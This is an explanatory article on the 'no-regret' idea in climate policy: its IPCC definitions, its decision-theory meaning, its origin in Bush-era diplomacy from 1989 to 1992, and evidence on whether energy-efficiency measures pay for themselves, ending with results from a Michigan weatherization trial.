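# The no-regret concept in climate policy: what it promised, what it achieved, and what it suggests for consensus measures on AI

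## What does "no-regret" mean in climate policy?

In climate policy, a no-regret measure is one worth taking whether or not climate change turns out to be serious. Insulating a draughty building is a common example. The owner saves on fuel and the neighbours breathe slightly cleaner air, so the work would be worthwhile even if global warming proved milder than scientists expect. The appeal is political as much as economic, because people who disagree about the threat can support the same measure for different reasons. Governments have relied on that kind of agreement since 1989, and people who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence will advance now defend some AI policies with a similar argument.

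The no-regret label covers both mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means reducing the sources of greenhouse gases, for instance by closing a coal plant, or enlarging the sinks, such as forests, that take them out of the air. Adaptation means adjusting to actual or expected changes in the climate, for instance by raising a sea wall, to limit the harm or exploit the opportunities. The UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP) guidance note *Identifying adaptation options* (2007) argues for doing both, because past emissions already commit the world to some warming, and without mitigation the warming could go beyond what people can adapt to.

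The usual definition on the mitigation side comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies set up in 1988 to assess published climate research for governments. The panel reports every few years, and its *Synthesis Report* (2007) describes these assessments as standard works of reference for policymakers. Banuri, Barker and colleagues (2001) drafted the summary of the 2001 assessment's volume on mitigation, and an IPCC session in Accra approved it in detail as the panel's formally agreed statement on the subject. The passage on no-regret options is in that volume's chapter on estimating costs.

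### Negative net cost

In the IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, a short subsection of that chapter, a no-regret option is a way of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that has a negative net cost. Written out:

net cost = cost of carrying out the measure − direct benefits − indirect benefits

A measure qualifies if its net cost is below zero. In principle, the calculation includes everything, even effects on people who have no part in the decision, such as the health of people living downwind of a power station. Vanuatu's national advisory board on climate change (NAB) publishes a slightly looser definition, in which the benefits need only equal the cost to society.

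By convention, analysts do not count the climate damage that a measure helps to avoid. If they did, the result would depend on how bad they expected climate change to be, and a sceptic and an alarmed scientist would get different results for the same measure. Without it, they get the same result, which is why the label is useful. A measure can therefore be well worth adopting without being no-regret, for example if it has a net cost of 5 but prevents 50 in climate damage.

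The IPCC's *Market efficiency* (2007), from the next assessment, traces the gains to three sources. Markets may work badly, so that removing an obstacle saves money. A measure may have co-benefits, which are gains beyond its main aim, such as cleaner air from burning less coal. There may also be a double dividend, in which the government uses carbon tax revenue to cut other taxes that discourage work or investment. Some economists object that governments should get rid of bad taxes anyway, so climate policy deserves no credit for it. The objection arguably applies to the other two sources as well, since a government could clean the air with filters or repair a badly designed rental market without any climate policy. How much of the gain belongs to the climate measure depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the measure.

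The 2001 passage also mentions a broader definition, under which a no-regret policy must not, in hindsight, have prevented an even better outcome through lock-in or some other irreversible effect. For example, a utility that replaces an old coal plant with a more efficient one burns less fuel, saves money and emits less, so the replacement easily passes the negative-cost test. But it also commits the utility to coal for decades, perhaps just before a much cleaner alternative becomes cheap. The IPCC set the broader definition aside because the mitigation literature had not adopted it, and the narrow one became standard.

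### Why a free gain needs an inefficient economy

If insulation has a negative cost, meaning that it saves more than it costs, why has the owner not already installed it? Economists argued about this at length, and the 2001 chapter summarizes the argument in a single diagram.

On a graph with emissions reduction, E, on the horizontal axis and economic output, Q, on the vertical axis, the production frontier, F, is a downward-sloping curve that shows the most output an economy can produce at each level of emissions reduction. In an invented example, the frontier passes through the points (E = 20, Q = 100) and (E = 30, Q = 95).

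An economy at the first point is already on the frontier. To cut emissions by 10 more units, it has to move along the curve to the second point, which lowers output by 5 units. Every further cut lowers output, so no measure in this economy is no-regret.

An economy at point O, with E = 20 and Q = 95, cuts emissions as much as the first economy did but produces less because it wastes something. It can move straight right to E = 30 without losing output, move straight up to Q = 100 without emitting more, or do some of each. O and the two points on the frontier form a rough triangle that contains every free gain. Free gains therefore exist only if the economy operates below its frontier. They are also limited, since an economy that reaches the frontier must give up output for each further cut. The IPCC's *Global, Regional, and National Costs and Ancillary Benefits*, another chapter of the 2001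 volume, warns that costs may rise quickly beyond a certain level of mitigation even where many measures have negative costs.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but nobody can observe the frontier. Its position depends on how resources are distributed, how technology develops and, because economists add unlike goods together at market prices, what people prefer. In practice, analysts assume where the economy stands relative to the frontier. Those who build bottom-up models, which add up the costs of particular technologies sector by sector, mostly place it below the frontier, usually after examining actual production practices. Those who build top-down models of the whole economy place it on the frontier, so they will never find a no-regret measure, however many exist. Two teams studying the same country can therefore disagree about whether cutting emissions has a net cost or a net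 benefit simply because they started from different assumptions.

Bottom-up modellers can also overlook drawbacks that matter to people. The *Executive Summary* of the IPCC's costing chapter acknowledges that people may leave a carbon-saving option unused because of relative prices and preferences, with no market failure involved. A family may know that a new heating system would pay for itself and still not want builders in the house for three weeks. An engineer who ignores this disruption will count the system as a no-regret option, although the family has a reasonable objection to it. How much of the apparent no-regret potential remains once such drawbacks are counted is an empirical question that economists have disputed for decades.

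From the diagram the IPCC authors draw three conditions, which they say the existence of a no-regret potential implies:

- markets and institutions do not work perfectly, for reasons such as poor information, distorted prices, weak competition, bad regulation, unclear property rights or limited access to finance;
- governments can identify and carry out policies that correct these failures at a cost no larger than the benefits;
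- governments decide to remove, selectively, those failures that raise emissions.

The requirement of a government decision looks out of place, because a potential can exist whether or not anybody decides to use it. The IPCC's *System Boundaries*, a passage in the same report's technical summary, omits the requirement, which makes better sense as a condition for turning the potential into lower emissions. The word "selectively" matters because correcting market failures at random would make the country richer without necessarily reducing emissions. From point O, an economy can also move straight up, to higher output with no fall in emissions. Easier credit, for example, may pay for a second car as easily as for insulation.

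### A potential is not yet a policy

The same paper calls the existence of market failures "a necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for carrying out no-regret measures, because the people who would have to act do not face the costs counted in the social calculation.

The difference can be large because analysts and private investors discount future savings, which are worth less than money today, at different rates. For mitigation projects in developed countries, the IPCC considered rates of 4% to 6% probably justified, while private investors typically want returns of around 10% to 25%. A hypothetical insulation job might cost 100 and save 15 a year for ten years. At 5%, the savings are worth about 116 today, so the net cost to society is −16 and the job qualifies as no-regret. At 20%, the same savings are worth about 63, so the owner, also calculating correctly, sees a loss of 37.

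A government that wants the insulation installed has to bridge that gap with a subsidy, a building standard, a loan scheme or an information campaign, each of which has a cost. The 2001 report's *Glossary* includes institutional changes, information requirements and economic incentives in implementation costs. If running the scheme costs society 20 per installation, the net cost goes from −16 to +4, and the measure is no longer no-regret. It may still be well worth doing for the climate, but a climate sceptic no longer has the same reason to support it.

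This problem occurs in practice. The IPCC noted in 2001 that most costing studies had left out some of the external and implementation costs, and it repeated the point almost word for word in 2007. Anyone reading an estimate of a country's no-regret potential should therefore first check whether it includes the cost of getting people to act.

### No-regret, low-regret and win-win in adaptation

The mitigation test does not work for adaptation. An analyst can justify insulation without counting avoided climate damage, because insulation also saves fuel. But nearly all the benefit of a sea wall is avoided weather damage. Adaptation planners therefore include climate effects and assess measures under a range of possible climates. UKCIP defines a no-regret adaptation measure as one that delivers net social and economic benefits whatever the extent of future climate change. Such a measure normally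 already has net benefits under today's weather.

Repairing leaky water mains is the standard example of a no-regret measure. ClimateXChange's *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a brief for the Scottish Government, uses it because fixing leaks makes better use of water now and helps in a drought later. The brief's definition also requires that a measure involve no hard trade-offs with other policy objectives. Other definitions are less strict. Hallegatte (2010), in a slide presentation on adaptation under uncertainty, required only that a measure have benefits without climate change and under most climate scenarios, so a measure that does badly in one scenario can still qualify.

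The terms low-regret and win-win are easily confused with no-regret. A low-regret measure costs relatively little and may bring large benefits, but most of them arrive only if the climate changes as projected. Building drains a little wider than today's rain requires is low-regret, because the owner wastes only a modest sum if the heavier rain never comes. A win-win measure reduces climate risk and also serves some other social, environmental or economic aim. For example, a green roof can cool a building, slow the run-off of rain and save energy. A win-win measure is not necessarily worthwhile under every climate. In practice, the terms are applied loosely. In the UKCIP note, avoiding building on flood plains counts as no-regret, but restricting development in flood-prone areas counts as low-regret.

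None of these terms covers lock-in. Hallegatte and the Canadian advisory report *Degrees of Change* both list reversible strategies separately from no-regret ones. *Degrees of Change* also explains why lock-in matters. Coastal defences can work well as long as somebody maintains them, but once they are built, governments have little incentive to discourage further building along the seafront.

### Regret in decision theory

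The word "regret" also has a technical meaning, which is older than climate policy and stricter than the policy label. In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. If V(k, s) is the pay-off of option k in scenario s, then

regret(k, s) = (highest pay-off of any option in scenario s) − V(k, s)

A cautious planner who cannot put probabilities on the scenarios may compare the largest regret each option could cause and choose the option with the smallest. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret.

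An invented example shows how far the two meanings can differ. A town has enough money either to repair its leaking water mains or to build a flood defence, and it does not know whether the local climate will stay as it is, change moderately or change severely. The table gives each option's pay-off compared with doing nothing, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | No change | Moderate change | Severe change | Maximum regret |
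|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 (10) | 0 (40) | 0 (300) | 300 |
| Repair leaks | +10 (0) | +10 (30) | +12 (288) | 288 |
| Build flood defence | −30 (40) | +40 (0) | +300 (0) | 40 |

Leak repair has a positive pay-off in every column, so it is a no-regret measure by any of the adaptation definitions above. The flood defence is not, because it loses money if the climate doesn't change. Yet the maximum regret of leak repair is 288, against 40 for the defence. Under severe change, a town that chose leak repair would have almost as much regret as one that did nothing.

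The two uses of the term are consistent because they involve different comparisons. Planners who apply the policy label compare a measure with inaction, whereas regret in decision theory compares it with the best available alternative. Removing the flood defence from the options reduces the maximum regret of leak repair from 288 to zero, even though the repair itself is unchanged. An option with zero regret in every scenario is always at least as good as doing nothing, but an option that is always at least as good as doing nothing can still have regret if another option is better.

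*Climate adaptation* (Willows, Reynard and colleagues, 2003), an influential British guide to decisions under climate uncertainty, uses both meanings. In a box on decision rules, it reserves "no regret" for an option that has the highest pay-off under every scenario, and remarks that choosing such an option is a formality. A few pages later, it calls an option no-regret if it is worthwhile now and in any future climate, and refers the reader back to the box for the method. By that method, leak repair in the example above would not qualify as no-regret.

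This does not prove that the town should build the defence. Minimax regret is one rule among several, and a fair criticism is that a single extreme scenario may dominate it. A planner who cares most about the worst possible outcome would repair the leaks, because the worst result there is +10, while the defence could lose 30. A planner willing to estimate probabilities would want to know how likely severe change is. If moderate change is ruled out, the defence has the higher expected pay-off once the chance of severe change exceeds about 12%. The label "no-regret" does not help the planner choose, because the choice requires figures for the alternative.

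The broader definition that the IPCC set aside would have covered part of the problem. Spending the only budget on the repair rules out a better outcome, at least if the climate changes.

If the town can afford both measures, it no longer has to choose between them. Assuming the pay-offs can simply be added together, leak repair makes the town better off by 10 or 12 whatever it decides about flooding, so it would not regret the repair in any scenario. Whether to build the defence is then a separate question, which still depends on the climate. The case for doing no-regret measures first therefore rests on their not displacing anything better, which they could do by using up scarce money, engineers, parliamentary time or public patience.

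Measures that buy time are also often no-regret or low-regret, according to Willows and colleagues. Managing demand for water, for example, may let a utility postpone a decision on new supply until forecasts improve. The merit of such measures, they add, depends partly on whether the extra time does bring better forecasts. They did not expect these measures to be enough, however. Costly options with uncertain benefits, such as new reservoirs, would remain, and each would need its own appraisal.

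## How did "no regrets" become government policy?

Global warming became an election issue in the United States in 1988. That year the Upper Midwest had its worst drought in half a century, and James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, told a Senate committee that he was 99% certain the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to answer the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". When Bush took office in January 1989, officials still had to work out what the promise would involve.

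### Baker's speech and Bolin's warning

Secretary of State James Baker was the first senior member of the new administration to speak on the subject. On 30 January 1989, he addressed delegates from more than 40 countries at a Washington meeting of an IPCC working group on responses to climate change. According to the Los Angeles Times article *40-Nation Environmental Panel*, Baker said that the world could probably not afford to wait until scientists had removed all the uncertainties. He said governments should begin at once with energy conservation, reforestation and cuts in harmful chemicals, and that these early steps should stand on their own merits. Saving energy, for instance, would also reduce American dependence on foreign oil. The chemicals were mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases that destroy the ozone layer and also trap heat.

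Environmentalists generally welcomed the speech. Rafe Pomerance of the World Resources Institute, a policy research group in Washington, called it "a positive shift in commitment" after the Reagan years, but said the administration had yet to show it would make actual decisions.

Bert Bolin, the Swedish chairman of the IPCC, said the same day that better energy efficiency was critically important but would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80% to 85% of the world's energy, and forecasters expected industrialized countries to burn 15% more by 2000, with faster growth in developing countries. On those figures, an industrialized country would have to cut its projected fuel use in 2000 by about 13% just to burn no more than before, but slowing or reversing the warming required substantial reductions. Governments would eventually have to decide whether to switch away from fossil fuels, a switch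 that is much harder than efficiency to justify on grounds other than climate.

Baker took no part in that decision. He withdrew from the issue after this one speech because of a potential conflict of interest, according to Hecht and Tirpak's *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* (1995), a history by two US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials.

### Where the phrase came from

A post on the climate-history blog All Our Yesterdays, *Jan 30, 1989*, traces "no regrets" to Baker's speech. The speech contains the idea, but the phrase does not appear in the newspaper report or in a summary of the speech in *Attached Background Material* (1989), a set of briefing papers that Frederick Bernthal, the assistant secretary of state in charge of environmental affairs, sent to a colleague on 9 February. In the summary, Baker recommends "prudent steps that are already justified on other grounds".

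On 27 February, Bernthal came closer to the phrase "no regrets". His policy paper for Baker, *Review of Key Foreign Policy Issues* (1989), recommended measures "that we would never regret whether or not global warming ever occurs" and gave the same three examples as the speech.

The phrase "no regrets" was in print by the spring of 1990. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, wrote in EPA Journal's *The Greenhouse Effect* (1990) that the administration had "coined a term" for such measures, "no regrets". In the same issue, the Yale economist William Nordhaus also recommended "no-regret" steps. That November, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called the phrase "the latest vogue" in her *Speech at the Second World Climate Conference* (1990). An earlier draft, held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1990), includes the remark that "it seems a serviceable description". By July 1991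 the phrase was in the title of a *Foreign Policy* article about the administration's international proposals, *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (1991), which Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, wrote with Rivkin.

The phrase therefore probably took shape inside the administration between February 1989 and early 1990. The only evidence that it took shape there is Reilly's word and Bernthal's use of similar wording.

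### How officials argued among themselves

The paper in which Bernthal came close to the phrase also gave reasons for not going beyond such measures. According to the paper, burning fossil fuels was the most important cause of warming, but a major cutback could be immensely expensive. Replacing the country's coal-fired electricity alone might cost half a trillion dollars. As long as scientists were so unsure about clouds and oceans, politicians would struggle to justify spending that much. Setting aside the expensive measures left the ones that nobody would regret.

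Even so, the State Department wanted the United States to lead. In draft answers for Baker to give to senators, which Bernthal included in the February papers, officials wrote that the country "simply cannot wait" because inaction would cost too much. The senators had also asked about the 1988 Toronto conference's goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005. The officials' draft answer was that governments should understand the costs and benefits before setting firm targets, and that the United States should not act alone. But *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s* (Wampler, 2015) quotes another memorandum from the same month, in which department officials warned that Washington could not persuade other countries to cut emissions unless it was willing to cut its own.

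By August 1989 the department was drafting ideas for a climate treaty. A declassified memorandum from that work, quoted by the National Security Archive (2026), includes the sentence "Protecting the climate per se is not our objective". The objective was to protect social, environmental and economic well-being from the effects of climate change. This position is defensible, and most economists would share it. But it treats a costly emission cut as a harm of the same kind as the damage it prevents, so a government that doubts the damage will reject the cut.

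Hecht and Tirpak name three White House officials as the most influential: John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff; Michael Boskin, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers; and Richard Darman, the budget director. All were unconvinced that the evidence for warming justified the cost of limiting it. They feared that a treaty would oblige the United States to pay for measures in developing countries, and they had no agreed estimate of what emission cuts would cost at home. Boskin's council put the cost of switching to cleaner energy at between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion up to the year 2100. The Congressional Budget Office expected a gradual carbon tax to affect national output by 1% to 2%. The Office of Technology Assessment, which also worked for Congress, concluded in 1991 that the country could cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost. The three men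 treated the disagreement among these estimates as a reason to refuse an emissions target.

Industry's competitiveness mattered too. According to press reports from 1990, reprinted in Washington Monthly's *Beating Around the Bush, Part II* (2015), Bush's top aides all thought the science was shaky and argued that European-style cuts in fossil fuels would put American firms at a disadvantage. Sununu reportedly had Bush's February 1990 speech to the IPCC changed to tone down its concern about warming. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*, Sununu acknowledged making changes but said they only brought the speech into line with policy.

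Two months later, opening a White House conference on global change, Bush described a television debate between two scientists. One warned that the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the next century, and the other that the country might impoverish itself "awaiting a warming that never comes". Bush spent most of the speech calling for more facts (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). A no-regret policy suited him because he did not want to choose between the two scientists.

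### What supporters hoped for

Reilly made the most optimistic case in the EPA Journal. He argued that burning less fossil fuel would reduce smog and acid rain as well as carbon dioxide. Phasing out CFCs to save the ozone layer would remove almost a fifth of all heat-trapping gases. Planting a billion trees a year would absorb carbon, protect soil and provide jobs. Cutting energy waste offered further gains, since Americans used twice as much energy per person as the Swiss and nearly three times as much as the Japanese, and neither country was poor.

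When the White House conference closed, Bush said that the CFC phase-out, new clean-air legislation, tree planting and other strategies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 15% in ten years, according to the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's text of the speech. But he also said that the government had developed these policies for a broad range of environmental reasons. If they would have gone ahead anyway, the baseline should already include the 15% reduction.

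The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, gave the hope some scientific authority in 1991. According to Hecht and Tirpak, its panel on greenhouse warming found that the country could cut its emissions by 10% to 40% at low cost. The panel assumed that economic activity would stay at its 1990 level, so economic growth would offset part of the cut. It also concluded that Americans would probably find a changed climate no harder to cope with than the worst conditions of their past, such as the Dust Bowl of the 1930s. Several members dissented from that conclusion, and the panel warned that some natural ecosystems would not survive in their current form. People who wanted early action and people who saw no hurry could therefore both cite the panel's findings.

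### A first step or a ceiling

People who used the phrase agreed on what to do first but disagreed about what should happen once the cheap measures ran out. They could use the phrase without settling that disagreement.

Thatcher treated no-regret measures as a first step. In her November 1990 speech she listed energy efficiency, new forests and less waste as sensible in any event, and compared them to an insurance premium that also pays dividends. She also offered a target of bringing British carbon dioxide emissions back to their 1990 level by 2005 as part of an international effort, and called for work on binding commitments. She argued that uncertainty was a reason to act, because warming might be faster than the models predicted as well as slower.

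Richard Benedick, who had led the American negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, proposed a similar sequence in the EPA Journal. He recommended a general climate treaty as early as possible, with specific agreements to follow. Meanwhile, he wrote, the industrialized countries should take whatever steps were feasible to slow the warming and buy time for new technology. The ozone negotiations had followed the same order, with governments signing a general convention in 1985, agreeing on cuts in 1987 and tightening them in 1990.

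Nordhaus took a position between the two sides. He estimated that the world could eliminate about a sixth of its greenhouse gas emissions at very low cost, but that the cost would then rise steeply, to around $12 billion a year for a 20% cut and $200 billion for a 50% cut. He therefore recommended research on the climate and on low-emission technology, along with no-regret steps, and thought it reasonable to stop there for the time being. If new evidence justified doing more, he thought governments should tax emissions at about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. He noted that some people would consider a carbon tax sensible anyway, because it would reduce oil imports, pollution and the budget deficit. On that view, the most powerful instrument available was itself a no-regret measure, and it was less clear than either side assumed which policies counted as no-regret.

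The oil industry argued that the evidence justified little beyond the cheap measures. Michael Redemer of Texaco, who chaired the American Petroleum Institute's climate task force, endorsed actions that were "sensible in their own right", such as using natural gas where it was cheaper than other fuels. He based his case against going further on two estimates. One study found that holding US carbon dioxide emissions constant until 2000, and then cutting them by 20% over two decades, would cost about 3% of national income. Nordhaus had put the identifiable damage from three degrees of warming at 0.25% of national income. If both figures are right, large cuts would cost the United States more than they were worth. But Nordhaus cautioned in the same magazine that such estimates left out much that has no market price, including ecosystems and health, and that the true damage might be higher or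 lower.

The justification for this limit was different for poorer countries. Mohan Munasinghe of the World Bank wrote that they would accept an inexpensive package of measures that also served their own development, but that going beyond their immediate economic interests would cross a "pain threshold". They had poverty and disease to deal with, and had emitted far less per head than richer countries.

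The meteorologist Richard Lindzen, who thought scientists were exaggerating the warming, objected even to the first step. He argued that if the models predicting large warming were right, mild policies would hardly affect it, so presenting them as a response was misleading. If the warming failed to appear, good policies would lose credibility for an irrelevant reason. Bolin shared the first concern but drew the opposite conclusion from it.

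### From slogan to negotiating position

Treaty negotiations opened near Washington in February 1991. Hecht and Tirpak describe three principles behind the American position. Governments should base their actions on "no regrets" because the science was uncertain. They should count all greenhouse gases together, including sinks, so that each country could look for its cheapest reductions, which reflected a preference for market methods. They should act voluntarily, without binding targets and timetables, because the Republican administration disliked government regulation.

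The European Community wanted specific commitments on the model of the Montreal Protocol. Germany aimed to cut carbon dioxide by 25% to 30% by 2005, a goal made easier by the collapse of East German industry, and Britain by then had its 2005 target. Hecht and Tirpak, who say they write from an American perspective, suspect that many European governments adopted targets partly to look like leaders, and that environment ministers wanted targets to use against their own finance ministries. They also note that European analysts mostly used simple bottom-up models, which found large savings from efficiency, while policymakers in Washington relied on top-down models, which found large costs. So the United States, which had made "no regrets" its official principle, relied on the kind of model that finds the least no-regret potential, while the governments whose analysts saw the most were asking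 for binding targets.

The rule about counting all gases also caused a dispute. In a 1989 statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, the White House said that CFCs accounted for about 25% of US greenhouse emissions. Governments were already phasing out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, so a country with that share could eliminate them, let its other emissions grow by a third and still report no increase. The Europeans objected. In 1991 scientists sharply lowered their estimates of how much CFCs warm the planet, and the United States eventually dropped them from the calculation.

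The United States softened its tone at the opening session, where its representative said the country would stabilize its greenhouse gas emissions at 1987 levels by 2000 (*U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming*, Los Angeles Times). But it would not turn that forecast into an obligation. When Britain suggested that Europe would accept the all-gases approach, excluding CFCs, in return for phased targets, the United States refused.

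The clearest test came in April 1992, shortly before the last round of talks, when an official analysis showed that existing programmes would bring American emissions in 2000 to within 1.5% to 6% of the stabilization level. Because the gap was so small, environmentalists and other governments assumed that the White House could now accept the target. Senior White House officials still refused, because economic growth, population or fuel prices might push emissions higher, and a binding target would then force the government to take measures that did cost something. The White House was using "no regrets" as a rule for stopping when the cheap measures ran out.

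British and American negotiators got round this with a deliberately convoluted paragraph that mentions a return to 1990 emission levels by the end of the decade but does not bind anyone to it. Several European governments accepted it reluctantly, because Bush would not otherwise attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. 154 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change there in June 1992. Its stated objective, to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", goes far beyond what no-regret measures could guarantee.

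Scientists who had followed the process disagreed about the result. In Waldman and Hulac's *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy* (2018), Hansen called the convention "exactly the right response" and gave Bush much of the credit. Michael Oppenheimer, a geoscientist who had observed the early talks, said Bush had passed up the chance to lead as he had on acid rain, where the law set a fixed limit on emissions.

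## Do energy-efficiency measures pay for themselves?

The no-regrets position of the early 1990s depended on the factual claim that a country could cut a useful share of its emissions and end up richer, mostly through energy efficiency. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE), which promotes efficiency, argued in *Saving Money and Reducing the Risk of Climate Change* (1991) that better cars, refrigerators and appliance standards would reduce carbon dioxide emissions and save more money than they cost. The IPCC (1995) reported a broad consensus in the literature that efficiency was worth pursuing whatever happened to the climate. But most of the figures behind that consensus were engineers' forecasts, and for a long time few people checked them against energy bills.

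### How much mitigation looked free

The IPCC estimated the potential for cheap emissions cuts in its *Summary for Policymakers* (1995), *Climate Change 2001* (2001), *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) and *AR6 WGIII Chapter 12* (2022). The tonnes in the table are tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts each greenhouse gas by how much it warms the planet.

| Assessment | Estimated potential | By when | What the estimate counts |
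|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 1995 | Energy efficiency 10–30% above its expected trend, at zero or negative net cost | Two to three decades ahead | Fuel savings and cleaner local air, minus costs |
| IPCC, 2001 | About 6.6–9.3 billion tonnes a year, with energy savings larger than direct costs | 2020 | Energy savings minus the cost of buying, running and maintaining equipment |
| IPCC, 2007 | 5–7 billion tonnes a year at negative net cost | 2030 | In principle, fuel savings and cleaner local air, minus costs |
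| IPCC, 2022 | More than half of 32–44 billion tonnes a year, at under $20 a tonne | 2030 | Money costs over the equipment's lifetime, without health or air quality |

The 2001 row is converted from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide by multiplying by 3.67. In *Table SPM.1*, the IPCC put the total potential in 2020 at 3.6 to 5.05 billion tonnes of carbon. The panel thought half of this would pay for itself in saved energy. It used discount rates of 5% to 12% and left out the cost of getting people to act, which it said could be substantial.

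The estimates differ too much in what they cover to be read as a trend. The 1995 figure measures efficiency, so the effect on emissions depends on how fast the economy grows. The 2022 figure includes measures costing up to $20 a tonne. Only the 2001 and 2007 figures are roughly comparable, and the later one is about a quarter lower even though it allows ten more years.

The world emitted about 43 billion tonnes in 2000, and the IPCC compared the 2007 estimate of no-regret potential with two scenarios for 2030, one of 49 billion tonnes and one of 68 billion. Carrying out every no-regret option would cancel roughly all of the growth since 2000 in the lower scenario and about a quarter of it in the higher one. So even if the engineers were right, free measures could hold emissions level if they were otherwise growing slowly, but could not bring them down very far.

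Buildings accounted for a large share of the emission cuts available at no net cost. The IPCC estimated in 2007 that the world could avoid about 30% of the emissions it expected from buildings in 2030 with a net economic benefit. In 2001 it had seen few such options in energy supply, where it expected cheap fossil fuels to dominate until at least 2020. Tech Brew's *The one IPCC climate tech chart you need to know* (2022) lists wind and solar power among the options that could already save money, along with efficiency, public transport, bicycles and more economical vehicles. Careful economists would not have called wind and solar power no-regret measures in 1990, but both had since become cheap enough to qualify.

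According to the caption of the IPCC's *Figure SPM.7*, the 2022 cost estimates leave out the expense of fitting variable wind and solar power into the grid, which the panel expected to be modest until 2030. The analysts assessed each option separately, so readers cannot simply add up the potentials. Babiker, Sugiyama and colleagues (2023), in *AR6 SYR Data for Figure SPM.7(a)*, put the uncertainty in the total for a typical option at 25% to 50%.

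### Why modellers disagree

Bottom-up modellers find large free savings because they start with the equipment that people own, much of it old and wasteful. For each boiler, motor or uninsulated wall, an engineer looks up a more efficient alternative, works out the extra cost, and subtracts the value of the fuel it would save over its lifetime. Top-down modellers start with historical relationships between prices, output and energy use, and normally assume that the economy is on its production frontier, which rules out free savings.

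If some cuts save money, a curve showing the cost of each successive tonne of emissions avoided starts below zero at today's emissions, point A, and crosses zero at point B. The IPCC's *National and Regional Cost Studies Assuming Large Potentials for Efficiency Gains*, part of the 2001 assessment, describes the controversy as a dispute about the area between A and B. Many bottom-up modellers also leave out that area because their software picks the cheapest possible energy system even when there is no limit on carbon, so their calculation begins at B. Whether a model's baseline includes waste therefore matters more than how much engineering detail the model has.

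In the IPCC's review of national studies, cost estimates from the same model sometimes differ widely. One Canadian team estimated the cost of meeting the country's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrialized countries. It found a cost of $20 billion without extra efficiency measures and a gain of $26 billion with them. In the United States, one group concluded that the country could close 60% of the gap to its Kyoto target while raising national output. The government's Energy Information Administration used the same model and estimated that reaching the target would cost 1.7% to 4.2% of output.

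By 2007 the IPCC's bottom-up and top-down estimates agreed in total but not for buildings, the sector with most of the no-regret potential. For measures costing under $20 a tonne, both methods gave a total of about 9 to 18 billion tonnes a year. For buildings, counting only the fuel burned in them, the bottom-up estimate was 1.9 to 2.3 billion tonnes and the top-down estimate 0.3 to 1.1 billion. The IPCC attributed the sector differences mainly to modellers defining sectors differently. But its top-down results also start at $20 a tonne, while its bottom-up results start at zero.

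A top-down model can show climate policy raising output if the modeller assumes that the economy starts out inefficient. The IPCC notes in the same report that a minority of models showed such a gain, for instance because the modellers had assumed idle resources or badly designed taxes. Models could not settle the question, so it had to be tested with evidence from actual houses.

### The energy-efficiency gap

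Economists use the term "energy-efficiency gap" for the difference between the efficiency investments that appear profitable and those that people make. It has several possible explanations, with very different implications for policy.

Some of the reasons people don't invest in energy efficiency are market failures. A homeowner may not know how much heat escapes through the attic. A landlord has little reason to buy insulation if the tenant pays the heating bill, and a tenant who expects to move in two years won't buy it either. A family may want the work done but be unable to borrow at a reasonable rate. People may also give too little attention to small, regular savings. If these are the main causes, the potential for free savings is real, and a government may be able to realize it with labels, building standards or loans.

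If other explanations are right, there is less to gain. A new technology may be unreliable or give worse service. Finding a contractor and checking the work take time, and the IPCC wrote in 2001 that such transaction costs may in many cases be a large fraction of the cost of a new technology. Preferences matter too, since many drivers would pay to avoid switching to trains. The IPCC thought these objections reduce the potential for emission cuts at no net cost but do not disprove that it exists.

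The forecasts of savings may also be wrong. If insulation saves a third of what the engineer predicted, a homeowner who declines it may be making a good decision. Economists spent decades studying the psychology and economics of the gap before many of them tested the forecasts on a large scale.

### The Michigan trial

In *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?*, Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018) tested whether efficiency measures pay for themselves in the Weatherization Assistance Program, the largest home-efficiency programme in the United States. Since 1976 the programme has insulated and repaired more than 7 million low-income homes free of charge. Before any work starts, an auditor enters the details of the house into a computer model, which forecasts the savings from each possible measure. The programme funds only measures forecast to save at least as much as they cost, at a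 discount rate of 3%.

The trial covered 34,161 Michigan households that appeared to be eligible. The researchers could not turn anyone away from a federal programme, so they randomized encouragement to apply. A canvassing firm visited and telephoned about a quarter of the households and helped them with the paperwork, while the rest received no encouragement. The researchers compared the gas and electricity records of both groups, which they could obtain for 28,888 households.

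About 6% of the encouraged households had their homes weatherized, against about 1% of the others. That small difference is enough to estimate the effect of weatherization. If weatherization cuts a home's energy use by 20%, for example, weatherizing an extra 5% of homes in a group should cut the group's average use by about 1%. The researchers worked backward, dividing the difference in energy use between the groups by the difference in participation. Because they had chosen the encouraged households at random, they could be fairly confident that weatherization caused the difference in energy use.

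The work reduced household energy consumption by around 20%. The auditors' model had forecast savings of 56 million British thermal units (BTU) a year for these homes, worth $653, but the measured savings were 17 million BTU, worth $233. The average job cost $4,585. Over 16 years, the average lifetime of the measures, the savings were worth $2,349 at a 6% discount rate, or about half the cost. Across a range of lifetimes and discount rates, the savings covered between 31% and 76% of the cost.

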